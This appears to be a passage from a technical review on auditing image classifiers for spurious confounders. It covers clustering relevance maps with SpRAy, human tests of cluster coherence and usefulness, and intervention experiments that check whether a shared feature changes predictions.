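The fourth step is needed because the clusters should reflect the confounder only if the network uses it. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and made it bold on most smiling faces and faint on most others. The network classified 94.0% of the validation images correctly. On a test set in which smiling and unsmiling faces had bold and faint watermarks equally often, its accuracy was 51.3%, barely better than guessing. The network clearly relied on the watermark, so a good clustering method should be able to find it.

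Finding a planted confounder shows that the procedure can work, but it doesn't show that the audited model is free of confounders. A method that finds a bold watermark in a fifth of the images may still miss a slight colour shift in 2% of them.

### Measuring success when the group is rare

Accuracy is a bad measure of how well clusters match a rare group. Suppose 8 of a class's 400 training images are unusual. Putting all 400 in a single cluster labels 98% of them correctly but finds none of the 8. Another method might return a cluster of 20 images that includes 6 of the 8. It makes 16 mistakes (14 false alarms and 2 misses), so its accuracy is only 96%, but it is far more useful.

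Recall and precision describe the difference better. Recall is the share of unusual images that the cluster contains, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Precision is the share of the cluster that is unusual, here 6 out of 20, or 0.30. The ARI also ranks the two results correctly, with 0 for the single cluster and 0.39 for the cluster of 20. Whether a precision of 0.30 is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone looking through the 20 images would probably notice what 6 of them share, but using the cluster as training labels would mislabel 14 images.

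### SpRAy with 8 unusual images in 400

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under these conditions in 2026, using five datasets:

| Dataset | What the network should recognise | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling faces | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
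| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles, which was too small, has two versions, giving nine variants in total. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the confounder and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and only the other has a rare group. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a rare group has 8 training images and 2 validation images.

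Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on each variant and clustered relevance from its hidden layers. They tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors, ways of preparing the maps, and four clustering algorithms. The algorithms almost never produced usable labels, though DBSCAN occasionally did. They therefore drew the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. They already knew what the confounder was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

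Even so, they obtained no satisfactory labels for four of the nine variants: asymmetric CelebA Smiling, both versions of CelebA Blond and symmetric Camelyon17. (Their text names the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling instead, but their tables contain results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

The next table shows how well SpRAy identified the rare groups, including the only symmetric Camelyon17 class for which it produced labels. Delzer and Bender report the group sizes and precision, from which recall can be calculated.

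| Variant and class | Images in the group | Images SpRAy assigned to it | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares symmetric, dark | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squares symmetric, bright | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Squares asymmetric, bright | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CelebA Smiling symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| CelebA Smiling symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
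| Camelyon17 symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Camelyon17 asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Follicles, less mature | 125 | 92 | 70 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Follicles, more mature | 114 | 145 | 92 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

SpRAy did very well on Squares, where the confounder is simple and covers most of the image. On CelebA Smiling, its labels were 96.4% accurate overall, below the 98% from putting each class in a single cluster, but it found 13 of the 20 rare images. The Follicles figures may be unreliable because the paper describes 576 follicles of the more mature kind but counts 774 when assessing the labels.

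The tiny size of the rare groups can't fully explain the poor results. In asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy found 9 of the 10 rare cancer images. But in the healthy class, which the confounder splits evenly, only about 67% of its labels were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Some of the clusters that didn't match the intended confounder may have reflected other features that the networks used. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped healthy tissue images with a black bar across them, and in this sample only healthy images had the bar. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed the background colour. The CelebA Blond network also relied less on gender than the other networks did on their confounders, so there may have been no clear gender strategy to find. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or backgrounds and did not test whether the networks used them.

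### Using the clusters to correct the network

Delzer and Bender then used the labels to correct the networks. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each of the four groups (two classes times two confounder values). Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does worst. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use a concept activation vector to make the network less sensitive to the confounder. CFKD retrains the network on altered images and needs no group labels. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, first with true labels and then with SpRAy labels.

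| Variant | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| CelebA Smiling symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
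| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

SpRAy labels gave lower accuracy than true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons, higher accuracy in 5 and the same accuracy in 1. They still improved on the uncorrected network in 19 of the 20. The exception was RR-ClArC on Follicles, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.8%.

The size of each difference means less than the overall pattern. In Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only 3 of 1,000 images in the symmetric version and 7 in the asymmetric one, so true and SpRAy labels should have given nearly the same results. Yet RR-ClArC gained 7.2 percentage points in the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost 9.0 in the asymmetric one. Only two differences in the other variants are larger, both for RR-ClArC.

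The probable cause is the validation set, which Delzer and Bender used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When a rare group has two images, one mistake changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. For symmetric CelebA Smiling, Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's much poorer labels, a difference that is hard to explain except by chance.

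CFKD, which Bender helped develop, beat every method that used SpRAy labels in four of the five variants. But it had an advantage over the other methods, because a network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert in checking whether each altered image still belonged to its original class. In a real audit, a person would have to check four altered images for every original.

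## Checking clusters against human judgement

Delzer and Bender knew which images contained the confounder, so they could score SpRAy's clusters against the right answer. An auditor of a real model usually has only the clusters, and a person has to look at them and say what the members share. People may see nothing in common, they may each see something different, or they may agree on a feature that tells them little about the model. Each of these failures needs its own test:

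| Question | Task for the raters | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do people see what the members share? | Pick the outsider from a set of cluster members | Guessing, and sets of random images |
| Do they agree on its name? | Describe the cluster without knowing the auditor's hypothesis | Agreement expected by chance |
| Does knowing it help them? | Predict the model's output on new inputs, or find its faults | People who saw no explanation |

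The first two tests measure coherence. The third needs more time and participants, but it comes closer to what an auditor wants to know.

### Picking the outsider

The auditor picks five random images from a cluster, adds one from outside it, shuffles them and asks raters which one doesn't belong. A rater who guesses has a 1/6 chance of being right. If 20 raters all guessed, about 3 would be right on average, and 7 or more would be right only about 4% of the time.

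This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so the raters should see different sets. If all 20 see the same six pictures and the outsider happens to be the only one taken at night, 20 correct answers are weak evidence about the cluster. To test a strategy within a class, the auditor should take the outsider from another cluster of the same class, because anyone can spot a zebra among five fire engines, even if the model uses three different strategies to recognise the fire engines.

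Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people 15 questions of this kind about ACE's clusters and 15 about hand-labelled concepts. Participants correctly picked the odd image out of six 99% of the time for ACE and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts. The clusters are clearly coherent, but both scores are too close to the maximum to show which set is better. The 99% was also measured after ACE had removed the segments furthest from each cluster's centre.

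Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) set a harder task in *CRAFT*. They showed participants five image crops from one class and asked which one came from a different concept than the rest, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. They then repeated the test with sub-concepts, which CRAFT finds by factorising a concept's crops again at an earlier layer.

| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value of the difference |
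|---|---|---|---|
| 36 machine-learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| 37 people without this background | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Both groups did far better than guessing, so the concepts are coherent. The evidence that sub-concepts are more coherent is weaker, since the difference was significant only for the non-experts.

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues showed people a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group suited it better. About three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This is limited evidence for the sub-concepts, because a narrower group usually suits its own members better. For example, a picture of a red parachute fits better among red parachutes than among parachutes of all colours, whether or not the network uses colour.

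The test also works for text. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a version in which people see four highlighted passages and pick the one that doesn't share the concept. Guessing gives 25% here, so raw scores from tests with four and six options aren't comparable. To adjust for this, an analyst can subtract the chance level $c$ from the share of correct answers $p$ and divide by the largest possible improvement:

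$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

If half the answers are correct, the adjusted score is 0.33 with four options and 0.40 with six. The adjustment corrects for guessing, but not for outsiders that are easier to spot.

### Agreeing on a name

Two raters can pick the same outsider for different reasons. One may have noticed that the other five pictures have a watermark, while the second may have noticed that all five show grass. A naming test reveals the difference. Raters look at a cluster and write down what its members have in common, or "nothing". They shouldn't know what the auditor suspects, because someone who has heard the word "watermark" will look for watermarks.

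Asking people to rate a name is easier than asking them to produce one, but it doesn't test whether they would have thought of that name themselves. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, participants saw three passages with a summary of the concept, then rated its consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility from 1 to 5. High ratings would show that people accept the summary once they have read it, but they might have accepted another summary just as readily.

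Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants to name the concepts that ACE found. They first showed participants four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class. Participants chose the ACE segments as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They had probably all noticed the same people, but an auditor testing "person" would cover the whole person, while one testing "face" would cover only the face.

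People agree less when they have to describe a group precisely. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed each cluster of a model's errors to three people and asked them to describe the images on which the model does badly. All three described the same group, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the clusters, and for 30% they described three different groups.

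To measure agreement, the auditor has to decide which descriptions mean the same thing, and this is itself a judgement that two people should make independently. Suppose two raters go through 100 descriptions and mark whether each one refers to a watermark. Cohen's kappa compares their observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two raters each mark 50 of 100 descriptions as referring to a watermark and they agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If they each mark 90 and still agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. In the second case, the raters never agree that a description does *not* refer to a watermark. The percentage of agreement doesn't show this, because it is 80% in both cases.

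Once a cluster has a name, the auditor can check how well the name fits. Ofek and Somech define two measures for rules that describe clusters of tabular data, which also work for names. Coverage is the share of the cluster's members that fit the description. Separation error is the share of all items fitting the description that belong to other clusters. In their example, a cluster of people from an income survey consists mostly of those aged 16 to 35 with between a middle-school education and a bachelor's degree. That description has a coverage of 92% and a separation error of 4%. They also reward short descriptions, since a list of every member's properties would fit the cluster perfectly without explaining anything.

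For images, someone has to judge whether each one fits the name. The auditor could mix 20 members of a cluster with 20 other images from the same class and ask a new rater to pick out those with a watermark. Suppose the rater picks 18 of the members and 3 of the others. Coverage is 0.9, but 3 out of 21 understates the separation error if the cluster is a small part of the class. If the class has 400 images and these 20 are the whole cluster, a rate of 3 in 20 would give 57 fitting images among the other 380, and the separation error would be 57/75, or 0.76. The cluster would contain only a small part of the images with watermarks, and the auditor would have to find out how it differs from the other watermarked images.

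### Predicting the model's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measure whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 723 passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Most participants also saw a heatmap with each of the five images. Nobody saw heatmaps with the new images, because a heatmap can reveal the prediction without helping anyone understand it.

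One comparison group saw no explanations, and another saw heatmaps of visually striking areas, computed without using the model. The second group tested whether having something extra to look at was enough to improve people's predictions.

The researchers used three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves:** a network that relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal
- **Leaves:** two plant families that people without training can't tell apart by shape
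- **Foxes:** kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused

In the two animal tasks, the network misclassified about half of the images that participants saw, so someone who simply recognised the animals would predict the network's output correctly only about half the time.

Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of participants who saw explanations by that of the group without them, and combine the three rounds into a utility score. For huskies and wolves, people without explanations were right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time. With Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, the figures were 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, giving a utility of 1.34. Fel and colleagues later tested ACE and CRAFT in the same way. The table shows the utility scores for selected methods.

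| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted the network's output more than 90% of the time in every round. On leaves, CRAFT was barely better than SmoothGrad. None of the explanations in the table helped with foxes, and participants who saw ACE's concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation. ACE's clusters had been almost perfectly coherent in the outsider test. The two studies used different networks and classes, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat coherence as a measure of usefulness.

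The ranking warrants some caution because Colin, Fel and their two co-authors all worked on CRAFT too. The heatmap scores also come from the earlier study, so different groups of people took part at different times.

Colin and colleagues tried to find out why heatmaps failed on foxes. Heatmaps that did better in a deletion test, which removes the highest-rated pixels and measures the drop in the class score, were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less. Similarity between the classes was a better predictor of usefulness, and heatmaps didn't help when the highlighted parts looked much the same in both classes. This makes sense, because knowing that the network used a fox's ears is little help if the reader can't tell what about the ears mattered. But CRAFT is meant to show which features the network uses as well as where they are, and it didn't help with foxes either, so the explanation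 is probably incomplete.

Participants should predict the network's output, not classify the images themselves. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of one group's experiments, warns that researchers often confuse the two tasks. People and networks are both good at recognising objects, so their answers will often match even if people have learned nothing about the network. In one of the group's studies, non-experts learned to classify breast cancer cells almost as well as the network after brief practice, and explanations made no difference. In another, explanations raised people's accuracy on similar-looking seagulls from 56% to 72%. This is useful for teaching people about seagulls, but it isn't direct evidence that they could predict the network's mistakes.

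An auditor can adapt the test to clusters. One group of participants sees the clusters and another sees the same images in random order, both with the model's predictions. Everyone then predicts the model's output for new images, which should include some where the suspected strategy would give the wrong answer. For the horse watermark, these could be horses without watermarks and cars with them. On these images, a participant who ignores the watermark will usually be wrong about the output of a classifier that relies on it.

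### Finding a fault nobody mentioned

People who can predict a model's behaviour after being shown its strategy might not find that strategy themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. Some of the classifiers were sound, while others relied on a confounder that the researchers had planted.

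The researchers told one group that the model might rely on such a signal and told the other group nothing. They tested SmoothGrad, TCAV, a method that lists the most influential training images, and a control with predictions only. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
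| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and had been told of possible confounders rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know the confounder. The table suggests a slightly milder conclusion, because people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV without being told of possible confounders still rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but the faulty model's median rating of 3 would not stop people from using it.

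TCAV's advantage also depends on having the right concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of the hand, with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the confounder. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had difficulty detecting the blur. When they tested only the usual medical concepts, the scores of the sound and faulty networks were too similar to reveal any problem.

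Heatmaps also raised false alarms. The researchers showed tagged images to a network that did not rely on the tag and compared its heatmaps with a map highlighting only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.41 to 0.63 for X-rays of hands and knees, and 0.73 to 0.81 for images of dogs. Several people looking at a cluster could therefore all independently name the tag even when the network does not use it.

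*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Even if an explanation contains a detectable signal, a person still has to notice it and recognise it as a problem.

Asking participants how much they trust a model can't replace these tests. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that simple heatmaps often raised people's trust without making them better at predicting the network, and sometimes made them worse at it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat predicting the output as only a proxy too, and value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions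 with AI, in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

Suppose auditors must decide whether to approve each of 20 models, 10 of which have a planted confounder. If auditors judge 11 of the 20 correctly from test results alone, and 14 when they also see clusters, the clusters add three correct decisions out of a possible nine. Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the largest possible gain before running a study, since no explanation can help much if people already decide almost as well as the information allows.

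### Coherent clusters can lead to wrong conclusions

People who agree on what a cluster shows can still be wrong about the model. Johnson and colleagues tested this with a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. They used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find clusters of images with many errors, and sampled errors at random for comparison. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images. For each group, they described where the model does badly and selected the images that matched their description.

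The researchers then checked the descriptions on a larger set of images. For a description such as "giraffes behind a fence", they would look for up to 40 matching photographs and measure how many giraffes the network missed. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the whole class. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

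| Source of the images | Images matching the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino's clusters led to significantly more correct descriptions than random errors did, while PlaneSpot's advantage was not significant. The two algorithms produced equally coherent clusters, so coherence can't explain the difference between them. Coherence also didn't predict which individual descriptions were correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the clusters from the two algorithms.

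Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network misses 30% of giraffes overall and 30% of giraffes behind fences. In 100 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it will make about 30 errors. An algorithm that groups similar errors may return 20 of these, and people who look at them will conclude that fences cause the problem. The cluster leaves out the roughly 70 photographs in which the network found the giraffe behind the fence.

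SpRAy's clusters allow a similar mistake, even though SpRAy doesn't select errors. If every photograph in a cluster of horses shows a meadow, people will probably name the meadow as what the classifier relies on. They may not check whether it also recognises horses on sand, or whether it calls an empty meadow a horse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that plausible explanations can be complete confabulations, and that a valid explanation has to give testable predictions. The meadow explanation can be tested, because if it is right, changing the background should change the output.

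The opposite mistake is to reject a real strategy because it looks meaningless. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a method that summarises a network's evidence in a few features. One feature highlighted the red spot on the heads of male downy woodpeckers but a different area on the females, which have no red spot. If either of two marks is enough to identify the species, a single feature meaning "one or the other" can explain the predictions perfectly. A rater looking for one shared property would probably answer "nothing". The same could happen with a property that people rarely notice, such as the smooth bands that Lapuschkin and colleagues had themselves added to the aeroplane photographs.

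An auditor should therefore be careful about discarding a cluster with a poor outsider score. If the cluster reappears when the clustering is repeated, it is worth testing whether the model treats its members differently. Someone who knows how the data was collected may also recognise a pattern that lay raters can't.

### Choosing what people see

Most ways of displaying a cluster make it look more coherent than it is. Johnson and colleagues showed the top 20 images of each cluster, and note that researchers who introduce such algorithms often describe the top three, five or ten themselves. Suppose 60 of a cluster's 100 images have a watermark, including the ten closest to the centre. People who see only those ten will confidently name the cluster after the watermark. If they saw ten random images instead, about six would have a watermark, and they could notice that the name doesn't fit the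 others.

The auditor can use a cluster's most typical images to propose a name for it. To test the name, the auditor should draw members at random from both the centre and the edge of the cluster and show them to different people.

The choice of clusters also needs care. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* observes that when a study asks few questions, readers may suspect that the researchers picked cases in which their method worked. It suggests running small trials followed by a large one, as in drug testing, and publishing the failures. In a single audit, the simplest safeguard is to choose the clusters at random before anyone has looked at them and to report the results for every chosen cluster. Otherwise, a study in which raters could name only 3 of 12 clusters could be reported as 3 out of 3.

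Control clusters show how much coherence people find in images grouped at random. In Johnson and colleagues' study, participants matched 8.8 of 20 random errors to a single description, so a cluster in which 9 of 20 images match is no better than a random set. A cluster with a planted confounder shows whether the raters can recognise a real strategy.

Clusters of the photographs themselves and clusters from a network with random weights are useful controls here too, and raters shouldn't know which clusters are controls. Both kinds of control will often look coherent, because they can group similar photographs whatever the trained network has learned. If people name the controls as easily as the real clusters, ease of naming isn't evidence about the trained network.

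### Automatic labels and judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can name thousands of clusters in the time a person needs for a few. It can also replace the human raters in all three tests, but the auditor has to measure whether its answers are an adequate substitute for theirs. Johnson and colleagues chose human participants partly because research from 2022 had found that models often generated nonsensical descriptions of clusters. Models have improved so much since then that this finding is weak evidence about current ones. But a fluent description can still be wrong, and the error may be harder to notice than in a nonsensical one.

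Johnson and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to rank the photographs by their similarity to each description. The researchers then looked through the best matches and decided which ones fitted. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because people don't have to look through the whole class but still make the decisions. However, the photographs that CLIP ranks highest may be unusually clear examples, and the network might do better on those than on the group as a whole.

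To test whether a model can judge images without human supervision, an auditor can have two people and the model label the same sample independently. If the two people have a kappa of 0.6 with each other and the model has a kappa of about 0.6 with each of them, it agrees with them about as well as a third person might. If the model's kappa with each of them is only 0.2, it shouldn't replace them. The model's agreement with people should be compared with their agreement with each other because some features are ambiguous, and no rater can agree closely with two people who often disagree.

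The sample has to include enough images that contain the feature, since a model that never detects a rare feature will still match human judgements on most images. The auditor should also check different kinds of features separately, because a model that detects watermarks perfectly may be poor at identifying blur or the angle of a horse.

Random control sets are even more important when a model names the clusters than with human raters, because a model asked for a common feature may well supply one even if there is none, while a person who sees nothing in common may say so. The auditor can include random sets among the clusters, allow "nothing" as an answer and count how often the model still names a feature for a random set. A second judge who hasn't seen the cluster, preferably a person, can then use each name to pick the cluster's members out of a mixed set. If the model that wrote the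 name also judges it, it may repeat its mistake and appear to confirm the name.

Replacing people with a model also changes what the tests measure. A model might find the outsider from differences in resolution or compression that people overlook. That could help an auditor discover a strategy, but it wouldn't show that the cluster is coherent to people. Similarly, if a model can use a cluster's description to predict the audited network's behaviour, the description contains useful information, but tests with doctors or inspectors are needed to show whether they could use it.

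## Measuring whether a cluster's shared feature changes predictions

Suppose every rater agrees that the photographs in one cluster of horses have a tag in the corner. The network may rely on the tag or on something else that appears with it. Perhaps one photographer took all the pictures at the same stable, so they also share the light, the background and the breed. High relevance on the tag makes it more likely that the network relies on the tag but doesn't prove it, since Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted a tag even though the network did not rely on it.

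To test whether the tag changes the network's predictions, the analyst has to change only the tag. Comparing scores for tagged and untagged photographs isn't enough, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The analyst can remove the tag from cluster members, add it to other images, or alter the hidden activations that represent it. Each change needs a control change of equal size, because almost any edit affects the output a little.

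### Removing the feature from cluster members

In this example, the network gives the members of the cluster a mean "horse" logit of 3.0. When the analyst paints over the tag, the mean falls to 0.5. Painting over an equally large patch elsewhere in each photograph lowers it only to 2.8. The effect due to the tag is the first drop minus the second:

$$(3.0 - 0.5) - (3.0 - 2.8) = 2.5 - 0.2 = 2.3$$

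The control patch should have the same shape and fill as the patch over the tag and cover about as much detail. Clear sky is too weak a control because painting over it changes almost nothing, and the horse's head is too strong. Averaging over several random positions that avoid the horse makes the result less dependent on any one position.

Storås and colleagues' experiment with endoscopy images had no such control. Pasting plain shapes of the same size in the same places as the instruments would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from covering abnormal tissue.

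A mean effect of 2.3 could come from an effect of 2.3 in every photograph, or from 4.6 in half of them and none in the rest. In the second case the cluster probably mixes two groups, so the analyst should look at the individual differences as well as the mean. They should also record the logits of the other classes, because if removing the tag lowers every logit by 2.3, the softmax probabilities don't change. The gap between the "horse" logit and the highest other logit is therefore a better measure than the "horse" logit alone.

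### Adding the feature to other images

Removal shows whether the network needs the tag in photographs that also show a horse. Adding the tag to photographs without a horse shows whether it can raise the score by itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both edits with the horse watermark. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* measures the effect of adding an artifact as

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

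where $X^-$ is the set of images without the artifact and $h$ is the function that adds it. The paper notes that adding is often easier than removing, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath and the analyst can only guess what they were. This measure ignores the direction of the change, so an analyst who wants to know whether the tag raises the "horse" score should keep the sign.

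The researchers cut out several artifacts that SpRAy had found in ImageNet photographs and pasted them into every validation image of 100 classes. The puzzle-piece pattern from the class "jigsaw puzzle" drastically reduced accuracy. The watermark from "garbage truck" barely changed it, which surprised the researchers because the watermark's cluster was clearly separate and its relevance was high. The watermark may matter less than the relevance maps suggested, or it may raise the "garbage truck" score without lifting it above the score of the correct class. Measuring the change in the "garbage truck" logit, rather than accuracy, could distinguish these explanations.

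A suitable control for adding a watermark is adding a scrambled version with the same size, contrast and position. The analyst should also check that the edit is visible in every image. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) added timestamps to ImageNet pictures, and black digits on a dark background hardly changed the network's activations. Such images would make the average effect look smaller than it is.

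### Altering a hidden layer

A mannequin's head appears in a different place and pose in each photograph, so it is hard to add or remove automatically. If a concept activation vector $v$ of length 1 represents the feature, the analyst can change the activations instead. As in steering, adding a multiple of $v$ strengthens the feature. To suppress it, the analyst moves every image to the same position along $v$ and leaves all other directions unchanged:

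$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector of an image, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $z$ is the mean activation of images without the feature. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = (2, 4)$ and $z = (1, 1)$, the image scores 4.4 along $v$, while images without the feature average 1.4. The difference is 3, so the projection subtracts $3v$ from $a$ and gives $(0.2, 1.6)$, which also scores 1.4.

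As a control, the analyst should move each activation vector in a random direction by the same distance that projecting out $v$ moves it. Projecting out the random direction with the same formula may change the vector by a different amount, because images may differ much less along that direction than along $v$.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* added a vector for mannequin heads to the activations of images from 100 classes. At one layer of VGG-16, the mean score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the mean score of "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53, with scores scaled so that the largest for each image is 1. This shows that the vector affects the score of "stole", but not that it represents mannequin heads, so the paper also computed heatmaps of what the vector responds to. At this layer, the heatmaps highlighted the stoles as well as the heads.

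### The effect on an image and the effect over a dataset

The tag in the example has an effect of 2.3 on an image that contains it. Its average effect over the class also depends on the share of images that contain it. If a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, the average effect is 0.2 × 2.3, or 0.46. If one in a hundred has it, the average is 0.023, which looks negligible even though the effect on each tagged photograph is still 2.3.

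An analyst should report both the effect per image and the average effect. The effect per image measures how badly the tag can distort a single prediction, while the average measures how much the network's performance on this dataset depends on the tag. The average can also change after deployment. At a hospital that tags all its scans, it would rise from 0.023 to 2.3.

The number of changed predictions also depends on the margins. If 100 of the 500 photographs in a class have the tag, and "horse" leads the next class by less than 2.3 in 60 of those 100, removing the tag changes about 60 predictions, or 12% of the class. This assumes that removing the tag lowers the "horse" logit by 2.3 in every tagged image and doesn't change the other logits.

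### Testing a ranked list of concepts

Methods such as ACE return several concepts for a class, ranked by importance. To test the ranking, the analyst deletes the concepts from new images, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's accuracy after each deletion. The reverse test starts with an empty image and adds the concepts in the same order. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls faster in the first test and rises faster in the second than it would with a random order. Random deletions should remove equally large areas, since a concept may rank high just because it covers most of the image. Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on ACE and concluded that its concepts are important for the network's predictions.

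Deletion tests can be too easy to pass. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) analyses a common one, in which researchers delete parts of the input outside the explanation and check that the prediction doesn't change. An explanation containing the entire input always passes, because there is nothing left to delete. For some classes, even an empty explanation passes. For example, deleting parts of a graph without cycles can't create a cycle, so a correct classifier will call it "acyclic" whatever the researchers delete. The same may happen with a network that labels a scan "normal" unless it detects a lesion. Deletion is uninformative in such cases, so the analyst has to add features instead.

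CRAFT varies the amounts of its concepts instead of deleting them, and measures their importance with Sobol indices, which come from the study of complex simulations. The index of concept $i$ is the share of the variance in the class score $Y$ that involves it:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid U_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

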